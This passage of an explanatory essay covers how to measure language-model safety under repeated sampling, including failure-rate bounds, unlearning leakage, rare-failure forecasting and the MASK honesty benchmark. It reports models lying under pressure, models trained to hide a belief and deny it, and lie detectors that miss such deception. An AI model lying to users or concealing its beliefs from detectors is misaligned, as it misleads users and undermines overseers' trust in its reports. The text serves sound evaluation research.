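| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample score | 99% | 99% |
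| Questions with at least one failure in 100 tries | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that a failure recurs when someone asks the same question again | 100% | 1% |

To tell these models apart, a tester has to ask some questions more than once. Either model will fail about 100 questions in a test of 10,000. If the tester asks those 100 questions again, Model 1 will fail all of them and Model 2 will fail about one.

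Neither model is safer in every situation. If a million people each ask one random question, both models will fail about 10,000 times. Someone who keeps asking the same question will eventually get a harmful reply from Model 2 whatever the question is, but will get one from Model 1 only if the question is among the 1% it always fails. Model 1 fails everyone who asks one of those questions, but a developer can find and fix its failures more easily.

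When a tester sees no failures in n replies, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% bound is the rate p at which n clean replies would still occur 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean replies, the bound is about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million clean replies.

What the bound covers depends on how the n trials were drawn. If a tester draws 30 replies to each of 100 randomly chosen questions and sees no failures, the bound for any one question is 9.5%. The 3,000 replies together support a tighter bound on the average failure rate across those 100 questions, but with only 100 questions sampled, the tester can't rule out others on which the model always fails.

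### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer reveals certain information, such as private data. Testers have usually checked the results with greedy decoding, but a single sampled reply containing a password is enough to leak it.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten them, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. A bound above 10% doesn't mean that the estimated probability is that high. With fewer than 29 replies to a question, a 95% upper bound is above 10% even if no reply leaks anything.

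They also drew 1,024 replies to one question from TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Some unlearning methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but quite different spreads of leakage under sampling. Across TOFU, two of the methods had the same average leakage under sampling as under greedy decoding, but leakage varied considerably between replies, so the greedy scores missed the replies that leaked most. Greedy decoding can also give the wrong average. When Scholten and colleagues sent harmful requests to three small models, sampled replies were more toxic on average than greedy ones.

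Leaks can be partial, so Scholten and colleagues also bound the probability that a reply leaks more than a chosen amount. With 95% confidence, this probability is at most the observed share of such replies plus √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of replies. For 1,024 replies, the added margin is 3.8 percentage points, even if no reply exceeds the chosen amount. The margin is large because the bound holds for every possible amount at once. A tester who fixes one amount in advance can get a tighter bound by counting the replies above it. If none of 1,024 replies is above it, the bound is 0.3%.

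Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows when someone asks repeatedly. Leak@k is the average leakage of the worst of k replies. If each reply either leaks the answer or doesn't, this is pass@k applied to a bad outcome. A tester who has n replies, c of which leak, can estimate it as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k replies picked at random from the n include at least one leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 replies to each TOFU question from versions of a model with one billion parameters. The table shows some of their results at temperature 1. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is their own.

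| Version of the model | Leak@1 | Leak@16 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

With one reply per question (first column), LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO, but with 128 (last column) it leaks on more of the questions. LoUK's score would have stayed at 0.049 if its leaks had all come from the same few questions, as with Model 1, and reached 0.998 if they had been spread evenly, as with Model 2. The actual figure lies between these, so one reply per question was not enough to predict it.

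The second row of the table is a reason to be cautious about Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. A model that never saw the data still "leaks" on 62% of the questions in 128 tries, presumably because some answers are easy to guess or the automatic judge accepts some wrong ones. Compared with that baseline, NPO leaves some of the information in place, but BLUR-NPO and LoUK score slightly below it at 128 replies. RULE scores so far below it that the model seems to avoid the right answer, which is different from not knowing it.

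A low leakage score can also come from a damaged model. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the free-text answers of the model unlearned with NPO leaked nothing because they were gibberish. Testers should also report how well the model still performs on what it was meant to keep.

Leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of sampled replies when temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but a company can't enforce such settings once it has published the weights.

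### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

If each prompt is used once, the chance of any failure depends almost entirely on the average failure rate, so the average is the right quantity to measure. But a small test may be unable to measure it. If a model fails once in 10,000 replies, a test with 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of finding no failures, although a million uses would produce about 100.

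Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the bad behaviour. They use these probabilities to define three kinds of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 0.5.
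- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad reply when each of the n prompts is sent once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad reply across all prompts, can be high even when the riskiest prompt has a low chance of producing one. If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a bad reply, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

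The forecasts rely on a pattern in how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts. If we write that probability as 10⁻ᵃ, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies a by roughly the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁴ among 100 prompts and 10⁻³ among 1,000. Then a has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 3/4, so we would expect it to be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and 1.69 (a probability of about 2%) for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

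They tried it on requests for harmful information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

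Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can compute directly from token probabilities. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and looked for useful harmful content in any wording. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would produce such content more than half the time.

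This evidence is useful but limited. The largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, while popular chatbots receive billions of prompts. A forecast based on ten prompts can also change a lot depending on the test set. Most importantly, the method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails.

### When every answer has to be right

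Some uses need a model to succeed every time. When an automated process makes the same decision all day, knowing that the model can usually get it right is little reassurance.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and they always succeeded at least once in four tries. But they averaged only 86% when the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts.

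That drop is close to what independent tries would produce. A model with a 97% chance of success on each try would succeed four times in a row 89% of the time. The result therefore shows that the failures are scattered across the tasks, as in Model 2, and not confined to a few that the models can never do. It reveals few failures beyond those already in the single-try score. The failure rates are also higher than users would see on easy tasks in general, because the writers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries.

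Repeated runs can separate models whose first-run scores are statistically indistinguishable. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first-run scores overlapped. But Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in all three runs, while Sol did so for only 16.

Sending the same prompt repeatedly can still understate how much a model's answers vary, since real users word their questions differently. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares variation between wordings with variation between replies to the same wording, using four models, seven wordings of each question and five replies to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two replies were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings. With Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, 17.2% of such pairs differed,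 compared with 6.6% of pairs from the same wording. The unlearning bounds above all apply to fixed prompts, so they don't cover the risk from rewording.

### Is a contradiction a lie?

Some honesty tests check whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its normal answers. If the model samples its answers, some contradictions will occur by chance.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, guard against this to some extent. Their test has 1,500 items, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press release. They proceed as follows:

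1. They send the pressure prompt once.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
3. A language model extracts the answer from each reply. If the unpressured answers disagree, they record "no belief" and do not count a lie. If those answers agree and the pressured one contradicts them, they count a lie.

By this measure, GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Larger models knew more of the facts but were not more honest.

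We can calculate how many of these lies could be due to chance. Suppose pressure has no effect, so the model that matches p draws every reply from its usual distribution. If the tester compared one unpressured reply with one pressured reply, the two would differ on 54% of questions. Requiring three matching unpressured replies reduces the share of questions wrongly scored as lies to 11%, because most questions then count as "no belief".

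The share can't be much higher for any other distribution. An answer with probability q appears three times in a row and then fails to appear with probability q³(1 − q). Adding this up over all the answers never gives more than 4/27, or about 15%. Chance can therefore explain only a minority of GPT-4o's lies. (The limit doesn't apply to one of the six types of item, where the prompt itself supplies the facts and Ren and colleagues don't ask about beliefs.)

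Ren and colleagues also report a stricter score, under which an item counts as a lie if any of ten pressured replies contradicts the model's belief. GPT-4o's rate rises from 44.5% to 63.0%. If it had been equally likely to lie on every item, the rate would have been above 99%, so its lies are concentrated on certain items. The stricter score helps show what a persistent user might see, but it is much weaker evidence of lying, because more replies give more chances for random variation to look like a lie. Suppose a model gives one answer 85% of the time and another 15% of the time, whether or not it is under pressure. If three unpressured replies are used to establish its belief, chance alone produces a "lie" on about 10% of such items with one pressured reply and about 50% with ten.

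As a control, the tester could ask a fourth unpressured question after the three unpressured replies and apply the same rule to the answer. Any "lies" this produces are due to sampling, and the tester can compare their rate with the rate under pressure. Without a control, a change that only makes a model's answers more consistent could look like an improvement in honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that altering the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, with one pressured reply per item. Chance contradictions alone can't explain a gain that large, but they might explain a gain of five points.

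A contradiction may be more than random variation and still not be a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can change what a model believes, in which case its reply under pressure may be sincere. The model may also be playing a character without intending to mislead anyone. They accept that MASK was designed to measure how prone a model is to lying overall, but warn against using its labels to decide whether a particular reply was deceptive. Ren and colleagues did ask GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time.

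Contradictions are even harder to interpret when a model is unsure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that someone who considers several answers possible can take a question about the answer as a request for either the answer they believe or the probability they give to each. If a model's credences in the three towns were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, replying "A" once and "B" another time would express those credences badly, but would not show that either reply was a lie.

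A model's behavior in other tasks is stronger evidence of what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One of them treated the user as female and said so in its written reasoning. It used feminine word forms when translating the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it claimed to have no information about the user's gender. This contradiction is much better evidence of a lie than two different answers to the same question.

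Cooney and colleagues also note that one dangerous action can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Repeating the test helps show whether the action will recur, but not why it happened. They found that existing lie detectors can't reliably determine the reason either. Three detectors that didn't use the model's reasoning had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on models prompted to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the specially trained models, where guessing would get 50%.

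### When a better score means more harm

Scoring the distribution does not automatically solve these problems, because proper scoring rules don't measure how harmful each wrong answer is. Suppose A, B and C are now drug doses, and a patient who wrongly receives dose C is badly hurt. We give a wrong A or B a harm of 1 and a wrong C a harm of 100.

| Answer distribution | Expected Brier score | Share of replies that are a wrong C | Average harm |
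|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (matches p) | 0.460 | 9% | 9.45 |
| 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.445 | 0% | 0.51 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 0.200 | 0% | 0.40 |

The model with the best Brier score does by far the most harm. Removing C altogether worsens the Brier score by only 0.015 points and prevents about 95% of the harm. The log score is even less suitable here because it gives a score of minus infinity to any model that never says C.

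The Brier score is also insensitive to rare but dangerous answers. Suppose the right answer is certain and a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand replies. Its Brier score is only two millionths worse than a perfect model's, yet a million uses would produce about a thousand dangerous answers.

The mistake in both cases is to use one distribution both to express uncertainty and to choose recommendations. If C has a 10% chance of being right, a medical system should assign it that probability, and a proper score is a good test of whether it does. But the system should not therefore recommend C to one patient in ten. It could recommend the dose with the lowest expected harm and state its uncertainty, or refer the question to a doctor. A tester can then apply a proper score to the stated probabilities and measure harm from the actual recommendations.

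### Choosing the quantity to report

The right measure depends on who will use the model, how often they will ask, and what one failure would cost.

| Safety question | Quantity to report | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm will ordinary use cause? | Average failure rate, weighted by severity | One reply to each of many realistic prompts |
| Can a persistent user get a harmful reply to a particular prompt? | Chance of at least one failure in N tries, with an upper bound | Many replies to that prompt |
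| Will any of a very large number of prompts cause a rare failure? | Aggregate risk and worst-query risk | Elicitation probabilities and a forecast of the worst ones |
| Can an automated process rely on the model? | Share of tasks on which every try succeeds | Repeated tries with several wordings |
| Has a model forgotten something? | Leak@k, compared with a model that never saw the data | Many replies, plus a test of the abilities it should keep |
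| Does pressure make a model say what it otherwise denies? | Rate of contradiction under pressure, compared with the rate without it | Repeated questions with and without pressure |
| Does a model know how uncertain it is? | Brier score | Two or more replies per question, or stated probabilities |

A tester can use the same replies for more than one of these measurements. One reply to every prompt gives the average, and the tester can then draw the remaining samples from the prompts that matter most. Jones and colleagues suggest a version of this for forecasting, in which the tester stops sampling any prompt that seems unlikely to be among the worst. This could save many samples, but stopping early can miss failures. A prompt that produces ten safe replies in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so when a single failure would be very serious, the tester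 should keep sampling even prompts that look safe.
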